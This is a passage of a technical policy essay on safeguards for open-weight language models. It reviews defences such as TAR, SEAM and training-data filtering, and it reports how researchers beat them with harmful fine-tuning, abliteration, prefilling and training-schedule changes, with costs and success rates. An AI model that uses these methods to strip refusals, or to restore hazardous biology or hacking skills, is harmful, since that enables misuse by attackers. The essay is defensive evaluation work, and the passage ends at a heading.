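where D_c is a set of ordinary examples and L_couple is low when learning from D_h would hurt performance on D_c. One such method, SEAM, compares the direction of training that lowers the harmful loss with the direction that lowers the ordinary loss. It trains the model until the two point in opposing directions, so that a step towards compliance is also a step away from competence.

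The added terms act on the weights only before release, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that long enough training afterwards would move a model beyond any disturbance, simulated attack or coupling its developer had prepared for.

### Letting the attack run longer

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The six were Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning (robust alignment), Booster and CTRAP (look-ahead), and SDD (coupling). They then fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, each time making three passes through 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. That gave 72 runs (6 × 4 × 3), plus 12 on undefended models. An automatic judge scored replies to 1,000 other harmful requests by how useful they were for the harmful purpose, from 0 to 1. A 600-question test measured general ability.

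All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

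Some runs went less well for the attacker. The table shows four results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

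Vaccine failed completely on Llama-2, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP partly worked as intended. The final model lost 13% of its ability score, which fails a usefulness condition that allows a 10% loss, but an earlier checkpoint might have been harmful and still passed. The attack on VAA's Qwen3 model damaged it so badly that few attackers would want it.

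VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of lasting resistance, and it held at all three learning rates. But the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 on general ability at release, and the defence lowered that score by more than a third before any attack.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, which can distort a comparison between defences. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a RepNoise model under one attack had a harmful score of 15.7 with the first seed but 44.4 and 36.9 with two others. A newer defence, BECON, stayed between 24.6 and 27.5, so the first seed alone would have ranked the two the wrong way round. A single seed matters less for the finding that harmfulness rose, because it rose in all 72 runs. None of those runs included an information-removal method, however, and three passes through one dataset is a limited attack, so VAA on Zephyr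 might fail under a longer one.

### Searching for a better attack

An attacker can also vary the attack. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, covers nine kinds of tampering: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one that disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among those where the model's usefulness fell by no more than 10%.

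In a test of 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had published defences built in, at least one attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

Sophisticated attacks had only a small advantage. The most effective, training the model on harmful requests written in the style of a jailbreak, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with harmful LoRA training, size didn't protect models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative.

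Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four, including Booster and SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet average harmfulness after the malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The seventh defence, TAR, helped slightly on one model.

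Several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues tried one with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful training data. They also searched for the best settings for two of the defences, Booster and TAR. Tuning Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning helped less elsewhere, cutting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.41 with Booster on a Llama 3 base model and from 0.39 to 0.22 with a version of TAR on the Llama 3 chat model. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences, tuned or not.

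The weakened attack better represents a careless modifier, whose scraped training set happens to include some harmful material, than a determined attacker, who has no reason to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps. A tuned defence might protect the careless modifier's model quite well, but the evidence for a large effect comes from one model out of three.

### TAR from 2024 to 2026

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) has had more outside testing than most defences. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it mainly to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. It starts with an initial safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. It then adds look-ahead training, which minimises

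λ_TR · (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated 64-step attack. L_TR is low when that model is still safe, and L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs balance these aims.

The choice of L_TR made a big difference. When it rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply over the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions widely over possible next tokens, which kept the simulated attacker's loss high throughout.

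TAR's developers tested the protected model with 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. After the attacks, the model answered an average of 31.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 57.7% for a model protected by an earlier method, RMU. Guessing would give 25%. The two adapter attacks succeeded, but the developers expected later work to fix this easily. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary safety training.

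Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR's biology safeguard by rerunning the published attacks, also investigated why it had sometimes held. In the failed attacks, the first training steps produced enormous gradients, and the resulting jump in the weights probably wrecked the model. A routine change to the training schedule avoided the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently. At least part of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have been the kind of early explosion its designers had tried to avoid. Training on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the attacker didn't need hazardous text.

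TAR had severe side effects. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results, in percent, for the Llama 3 chat model before and after TAR, when the model was not under attack.

| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with general harmful requests | 22.2 | 32.2 |

The hardened model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to weapons, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its original refusal behaviour.

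Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. The published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, one of the few improvements they found among the defended models. But its knowledge score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without TAR. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not fall on two others.

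The release of the TAR model made these tests possible, and the TAR paper itself reports the adapter attacks that beat the safeguard. The safeguard slows some attacks, but it fell well short of resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps in general, and few developers would accept the loss of usefulness.

TAR's problems are typical of attempts to remove knowledge after training. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these "unlearning" methods have tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. Even if a method does remove some knowledge, the model may still be able to use it when the user supplies it in the prompt.

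### Attacks that need no training

All of these defences are designed to stop an attacker who trains the model. Attackers often don't need training to get past refusals, because abliteration and prefilling can draw out information the model already contains.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration and prefilling on models protected by TAR and SEAM. Prefilling had only a modest effect on the largest models, while abliteration did far more damage. On one benchmark, abliteration raised the harmful-compliance rate of an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model from 13% to 85%. With SEAM the rate rose from 2% to 73%, and with TAR from 5% to 26%.

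For these figures, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as fulfilled if any version complied, so the attacker had many attempts. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

TAR therefore looks much stronger than SEAM, but its advantage may not be reliable. In a later experiment with the same model and benchmark but a different set-up, abliteration reached 83% against TAR. The TAR model in the first experiment had also lost considerable ability, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

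*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found the same weakness in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, which had kept its refusals well in Shang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Harmful responses increased substantially in all three when testers either combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling or suppressed the refusal signal.

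A developer can simulate abliteration as well as fine-tuning attacks during training. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a method from Kuo and colleagues, repeatedly abliterates the model and adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut the rate of harmful answers after abliteration from 93% to 49%. The model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

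ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues combined it with TAR on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Protection | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The combination is the best of the four overall, but an attacker can still get a model that fulfils between two fifths and two thirds of harmful requests. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks, or starting during pretraining, might make resistance more general. ART widens the variety slightly, and nobody knows how much resistance the approach could provide. An attacker can also combine methods that the developer trained against separately.

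### Keeping part of the model out of reach

Another proposal is to release most of the weights but protect a small part so that attackers can't change it. The model is then no longer fully open-weight, but users can still run and fine-tune it.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, designed such a part to stop a model from learning from harmful examples. Fine-tuning works by sending a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the network. Their method places an extra layer after the last ordinary one. If h is the list of numbers that reaches this layer for a given token, the layer outputs

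(hWhᵀ)h,

which is h multiplied by a single number. W is a fixed matrix. Every term in the gradient that flows back through the layer includes the product hW, so Huang and colleagues choose W to make hW almost zero for a reference set of harmful examples. A second component then undoes the multiplication, so the model's replies stay essentially the same.

A gate blocks the gradient whenever the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold high enough to block the gradient for the whole reference set.

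Across two models and three harmful datasets, malicious fine-tuning did not change the protected models' harmful-compliance rate. On one dataset, it raised the rate from 1% to 74% in an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, while the protected version stayed at 1%.

However, the test almost guaranteed this outcome because the developer's reference set covered the attacker's training data. For two of the datasets, the same 100 examples were used for both. If the gate blocks the gradient from every harmful example, training on those examples can't change the layers below the gate. Harmful examples from outside the reference set also tended to have low ratios, which is encouraging. But when some get past the gate, large enough updates can break the protection.

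The gate also hinders ordinary modifiers. On the hardest dataset, it let through only 79% of harmless examples for one model and 69% for the other, so the rest would not have contributed to a modifier's training.

The larger problem is keeping the protected part in place. Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain it, because they argue this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest merging it with neighbouring computations to make it hard to isolate, but discuss this only in theory. The added components don't change the model's replies, so the model would work just as well if an attacker managed to remove them. The experiments also limited the attacker to about 100 harmful examples and one graphics card. The gate acts only on training, so it doesn't protect against prefilling or abliteration.

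Partial protection could be useful if developers found a way to make the protected part inseparable from the rest. Until someone tests such a design against people trying to remove the protected part, the unchanged compliance rates are evidence about the gate, not the security of a released model.

### What limited resistance is worth

A safeguard that eventually fails can still deter some people and delay others. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best safeguards withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests, although research papers often report thousands.

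An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion parameters cost around $200. At that price, 500 steps would cost about $10, though the estimate comes from an experiment on filtered training data, a different kind of safeguard.

Larger models cost more to train, so their safeguards might be more expensive to remove. The post models this as

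C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost at size N₀, and k describes how cost grows with size. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, a model with 700 billion would cost $20,000 if k were 1. Nobody seems to have measured k for any safeguard. It could be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and an attacker might need fewer steps. TamperBench's tests of larger models don't settle this, since they measured how harmful the models became and not how much training that took.

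Any such barrier also shrinks with time. The post uses two rates of decline, 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware alone and 4.2-fold a year if training methods also keep improving. A $20,000 barrier would fall below $10,000 in about two years at the slower rate and in about six months at the faster one. To stay above $10,000 for three years, a barrier would have to start at about $27,000 at the slower rate or $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate may be too pessimistic here, because it relies on gains estimated for training models from scratch, which may not reduce the cost of removing safeguards as much.

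A cost of $10,000 might stop a petty fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter someone who can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon. The post treats safeguards mainly as a way to delay misuse while other protections are developed, such as defences against the biological threats themselves.

Removing safeguards also requires less skill as AI systems take on more of the engineering work in fine-tuning. An attacker who lacks the expertise can get help from another model, and public tools have already eliminated most of the difficulty of removing refusals.

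A weak defence is more valuable against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues note that a defence too weak to stop an attacker may still keep harmless fine-tuning from damaging a model's refusals, and a well-meaning modifier won't search for ways around it. The developer would still have to show that the defence works for this purpose and doesn't make the model much less useful.

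Even a safeguard that is expensive to remove protects a model only until someone removes it and shares the result. The expense therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to publish an altered copy, and the thousands of uncensored models already on Hugging Face suggest that many people are willing to do this.

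## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training should be a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because abliteration and prefilling can't extract an answer the model never learned. To restore the knowledge, an attacker has to collect documents on the subject and train the model on them.

Unlearning gives weaker protection because it starts from a model that already has the knowledge, as Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment showed.

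### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step filter that screens training data for biology that could help someone build a biological weapon.

1. A large language model reads 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which clears about 91% of the total.
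3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates the probability that each contains unwanted material.
4. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

The keyword search takes almost no computing, and the classifier used about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics cards. The share should be lower for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

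Mistakes in filtering take more work to fix. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

A filter can err by keeping dangerous documents or by removing harmless ones, and in a large training set even low error rates affect many documents. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 400 million documents is hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would miss 20,000 hazardous documents and discard about 4 million harmless ones, or roughly ten for every hazardous document it caught. A stricter threshold would miss fewer hazardous documents but discard more harmless ones. A filter that relies on a list of English terms would also miss hazardous documents in other languages, such as a paper in Korean.

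O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the training they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. In the last stage, which used more specialised text, the keywords flagged 9.36% of all documents. The classifier would have removed only 4.96% of all documents, keeping nearly half of those flagged.

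### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data, another on data filtered by keywords throughout, and a third on data filtered by keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage. None had chat or refusal training, so refusals couldn't explain a low score on hazardous biology.

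Measuring missing knowledge is hard because a model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

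They also found no overall loss on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Their tests included school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genomics, which overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The result therefore provides little evidence about the subjects where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss.

To attack the models, the researchers trained them on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but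 did not raise the filtered models' scores.

The filtered models did worse when attackers disturbed their internal activity in a way tuned to produce correct answers. This attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model couldn't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' guessing, which is a reason for a survival requirement to prefer tests that don't let the model compare options.

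This is much stronger evidence of tamper resistance than there is for any defence in the previous section, but it has limits. The models are small and deliberately undertrained, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the standard hazardous-biology test. The attack was also small. If the documents the filter removed were of average length, they held around 42 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as the attackers used. Most of that text was probably harmless, but someone with more text and computing power could train for well over 10,000 steps.

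O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with subtle or glaring errors, then added the rewritten documents to the last stage of training. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly under attack, but their scores on hazardous biology often rose. The fake documents may have made them familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

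### When the user supplies the knowledge

The researchers tested whether the filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts.

Users can easily add retrieval to an open-weight model by connecting it to a search tool or a folder of papers, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is persuasive for a single fact stated in an abstract, but less so for a capable model that can read fifty papers, notice which steps they leave out and explain the result to a beginner. The experiment tested only the single-fact case, so it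 doesn't measure how much a strong model could do with many documents.

Models with circuit breaking answered the same questions poorly even when given the abstract, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall. But an attacker who first fine-tuned a model on hazardous biology and then supplied the abstracts defeated every combination. Ordinary fine-tuning also undoes circuit breaking, so a well-meaning modifier might remove the added protection by accident.

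### Why filtering failed for gpt-oss

According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that the filtering applied to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI also tested with adversarial fine-tuning, was ineffective.

The breadth of the filter may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues removed about one document in twelve, including a great deal of harmless science. A company that wants its model to be good at science has a reason to remove less. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as suggesting that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole field but not when it removes only a narrow topic. A model trained on the rest of virology may need very little additional information to fill in one missing technique.

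Model size could matter too. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and larger models learn more from each example. They may pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses, or work out some of it from material the filter correctly kept. Nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because model cards usually leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing it spent on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several large developers' public statements about filtering and found that none said precisely what the company had filtered or how it had checked the result. Until developers publish these details, a claim to have filtered the training data only describes an effort and can't replace a test.

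### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The most prominent recent attempt concerns computer security. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. It also published a comparison with and without the cut, which developers rarely do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

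| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cut | 90.5% |

In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on.

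The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version still scored 47.7 points higher, about five sixths of that gain. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from something the cut didn't remove.

Part of the reason may be the point in training at which Moonshot AI left out security material. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, the first long round of learning. Maier reports that the company removed security material from an intermediate training stage and from the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This gave K3.1 Pro less practice at hacking, but the model apparently kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining.

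The rest of the gain probably came from general coding, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Writing an exploit means reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about where it breaks, and repeatedly testing and revising that theory. A model trained to fix bugs in large projects practises all of these.

Moonshot's stated aim, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. By Moonshot's own figures, the cut also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so the release gave hackers less than the uncut version would have. But a model can rank below its competitors even while the absolute level of hacking ability rises steeply.

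Government tests show how far that level rose. In July 2026, K3 scored 32.2% overall in a cyber assessment by British and American testers, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched an Anthropic model from June and was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest network. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive security, and it thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same.

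These tests used only the released version, so they can't show what the cut achieved outside Moonshot's own benchmark. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how long the cut would last under retraining. It may not last long, because the model already has the underlying coding skills, and exploits are easy to check automatically, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. The main obstacle to retraining is hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and training it takes considerably more memory than running it.

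### Which harms suit this method

Filtering works best when the harm depends on specialised facts that a model can't easily work out from other material and that appear in a recognisable set of documents. Biological weapons fit this description fairly well, and chemical weapons probably do too.

Filtering training data works poorly for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Writing a fraudulent email, for example, takes the same skills as writing a polite business letter. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has not produced durable safeguards against tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. That makes sense, since a few examples are enough to teach a fluent model to be rude.

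Security falls in between, because some of the knowledge is specialised but attackers and defenders both need it. Someone checking a company's systems looks for the same flaws as an intruder, and often has to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter that removed enough to stop intruders would make the model worse at these inspections, and K3.1 Pro's score suggests that the filter would have to remove a good deal of ordinary programming as well.

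Biologists face a milder version of the same problem. The hazardous-biology test covers subjects such as viral vectors, which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. If a model is trained to refuse, a provider can relax the refusals for an authorised researcher, as Palette does. A filtered model lacks the knowledge, so the researcher has to supply the literature. This could be an advantage for a closed model, because the provider could give a restricted library only to users it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who gives the model which material.

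### Which changes should leave the gap in place

The table assumes that the developer filtered a whole subject out of the model's pretraining data. The tests cited in the table are from *Deep Ignorance*, and the other entries are inferences from how each change works.

| Change | Is the model still unable to help? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, pruning or truncation | Yes, because these add no information | Inference |
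| Abliteration or a prefilled reply | Yes; it may comply but lacks the facts | Inference |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Yes | Tested on Wikipedia articles |
| Up to 10,000 training steps on the missing subject | Largely | Tested at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Much longer training on the missing subject | No | Inference |
| Merging with a relative that has learned the subject | Probably not | Inference |
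| Training on an unfiltered model's answers about the subject | Probably not, with enough of them | Inference |
| Documents in the prompt or a search tool | No, if they contain the answer | Tested on paper abstracts |

Filtering has its clearest advantage over refusal training in the first three rows. These rows cover most of what ordinary modifiers do, and the developer doesn't have to predict which tool or rounding method a modifier will use. The advantage is less certain for a medical fine-tune, since its training data could include some material on the subject the developer removed.

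Merging deserves more attention. Teaching a model a missing subject is expensive, but once one person has done it and published the result as an adapter, anyone can add it to their own copy in minutes. A requirement that covers merging should therefore exclude models and adapters trained on the missing subject. One that covers hostile training should state its budget in tokens of relevant text as well as in steps. It should also specify whether the tester may supply documents, because a filtered model can fail a question from memory but answer it with the relevant paper in the prompt.

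## Deciding what the developer should promise for each change

No single promise suits every downstream change, because some changes barely affect refusals and others remove them entirely. The proposal here is that a developer should choose one of three levels for each change:

- Full promise: the modified copy is as safe as the original, within the error of the test.
- Limited promise: the same holds, but only up to a stated budget or for a stated list of ingredients.
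- Disclosure only: the developer claims no survival and publishes the worst case it could produce.

A developer can reasonably make a full promise for a few named compressed formats. It can make limited promises for harmless fine-tuning, for merges with named ingredients, and for attempts to restore knowledge that the developer filtered out. It can't honestly promise that refusals will withstand someone who sets out to remove them, so it should measure what the model can do without refusals and use the result to decide whether to release the weights.

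### Five tests of what is reasonable

- Is the change foreseeable? A developer can't prepare for a technique nobody has invented, but it can expect people to quantize a popular model and to strip its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this for hostile changes, and calls for testing a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model.
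- Can the developer test it before release? It can test a named conversion tool, but not an adapter that doesn't exist yet.
- Does a working defence exist? For hostile changes, this means a defence that outsiders have tried hard to break and couldn't.
- What would hardening cost legitimate users? Hardening with TAR left one model almost unable to do school maths, which few users would accept.
- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? This test borrows from the economics of accidents. One test by the developer can save thousands of people from each testing the same 4-bit file, but only a hospital knows what is in its own training data.

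The developer should make a full promise only if all five questions have good answers. It should make a limited promise when it can test or defend only part of the range. If no defence works, or the only one that does would ruin the model, the developer can offer only disclosure.

| Change | Foreseeable? | Testable before release? | Working defence? | Cost to legitimate users | Cheapest preventer | Promise |
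|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization in named formats | Yes | Yes | Yes: support only formats that pass | Very low | Developer | Full |
| Running fewer experts | Yes | Yes | Yes: set a minimum | Some lost speed | Developer and deployer | Limited |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Yes | On sample datasets | Partial | Low to moderate | Modifier, with the developer's materials | Limited |
| Merging and stacking adapters | Yes | For named ingredients | Partial | Low | Modifier | Limited |
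| Training on a filtered subject | Yes | Up to a budget | Yes, in small models | Loss of that subject | Developer | Limited |
| Pruning and layer removal | Yes | For a few versions | Depends on retraining | Low | Modifier | Disclosure only |
| Distillation | Yes | For fixed recipes | Depends on the student | Low | Modifier | Disclosure only |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | Yes | Yes | No | High | Developer, by withholding the weights | Disclosure only |
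| Planted flaws in others' uploads | Yes | No | No general one | Unclear | Host | Disclosure only |

Every change in the table is foreseeable, so a developer has to address all of them. The other tests determine how much it can promise for each one.

### Reasons and objections

Compression gets the strongest promise because the developer can convert the model into several formats, test them, and support the ones that pass, without having to invent a defence. The promise should cover the conversion recipe as well as the developer's own file, so that it also applies to anyone who follows the recipe. Otherwise, a critic could say that it promises very little, since the developer chooses which formats to support and most people download conversions that someone else made. For other formats, the developer should promise only disclosure until it has tested them. It can make a similar promise for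 running fewer experts, but only down to a stated minimum, which will seem arbitrary to a deployer who wants to use one fewer.

Harmless fine-tuning is the hardest change to make a promise about. Training on general instruction data can lower a model's refusal rate by far more than 5 points, so a developer that promised a drop of less than 5 points for any harmless dataset would probably break its promise. It would do better to promise a result for a specific recipe: named kinds of data, a maximum number of training steps, and a set of safety examples that the developer supplies and the modifier mixes in. The main danger is that a hospital whose records are unlike any of the tested datasets will assume the promise covers them. The developer could make that mistake less likely by publishing, next to the promise, how far the refusal rate fell when the safety examples were left out.

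For merging, a list of ten ingredient models covers almost none of the merges people can make, but the developer has no evidence about the rest. It can recommend a general rule for choosing ingredient models as long as it doesn't present the rule as a promise.

Training the model on a subject filtered out of its original training data is the only hostile change in the table for which a limited promise looks defensible. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this training well, but they were small, and filtering did little for gpt-oss. A developer can therefore justify the promise only by testing such attacks on its own model.

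The results of pruning, layer removal and distillation depend mostly on the modifier's later choices, such as the retraining data or the student model. Companies like DeepSeek publish distilled models themselves and plainly expect others to do the same. That is a good reason to set a requirement for the official student, but the developer can't control anyone else's. It has even less control over planted flaws. A developer may know its own model better than a host does, but it can't inspect more than a hundred thousand derivatives. It can publish checksums so that people can recognise the genuine files.

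Promising only disclosure is most controversial when people deliberately remove a model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues believe responsible developers should build safeguards that withstand foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure. By that standard, a developer that expects people to strip its model's refusals has not done enough if it releases the model with only a warning. But no defence tested so far protects refusals without unacceptable drawbacks. A promise that refusals will survive protects nobody if an outsider can remove them for a few dollars, and a developer might rely on that promise to release a model it should have withheld.

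### When the base model is already public

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a chat model with its pretrained base adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base, which the paper calls a "safety floor." By this argument, the developer would not need to promise anything about such merges.

The paper's measurements don't quite support the idea that a merge is always at least as safe as its base. On a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the Qwen2.5-7B base scored 60.3, and all nine merges scored lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. All nine Gemma merges scored slightly higher than their base on hazardous knowledge. These differences are at most 2.6 points and may be noise.

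A bigger problem is that the argument ignores usefulness. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Model | Instructions followed | Toxicity test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| Merge, 90% chat model | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| Chat model | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The merge followed instructions almost as well as the chat model, but lost about two thirds of the chat model's safety advantage over the base. A base model that follows one instruction in five isn't much help to someone planning harm. An attacker could train it to follow instructions, but merging is easier.

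The argument also doesn't address accidents. People might make such a merge to get a less overconfident model, which was the paper's aim, and offer it to the public without noticing that it had become less safe. The public availability of the base model doesn't protect the people who use that product. The paper advises thorough safety testing of any merge. If the base model is public, a merge probably gives determined attackers little that is new, but a developer that has released both models should still test merges of them.

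### A worked specification

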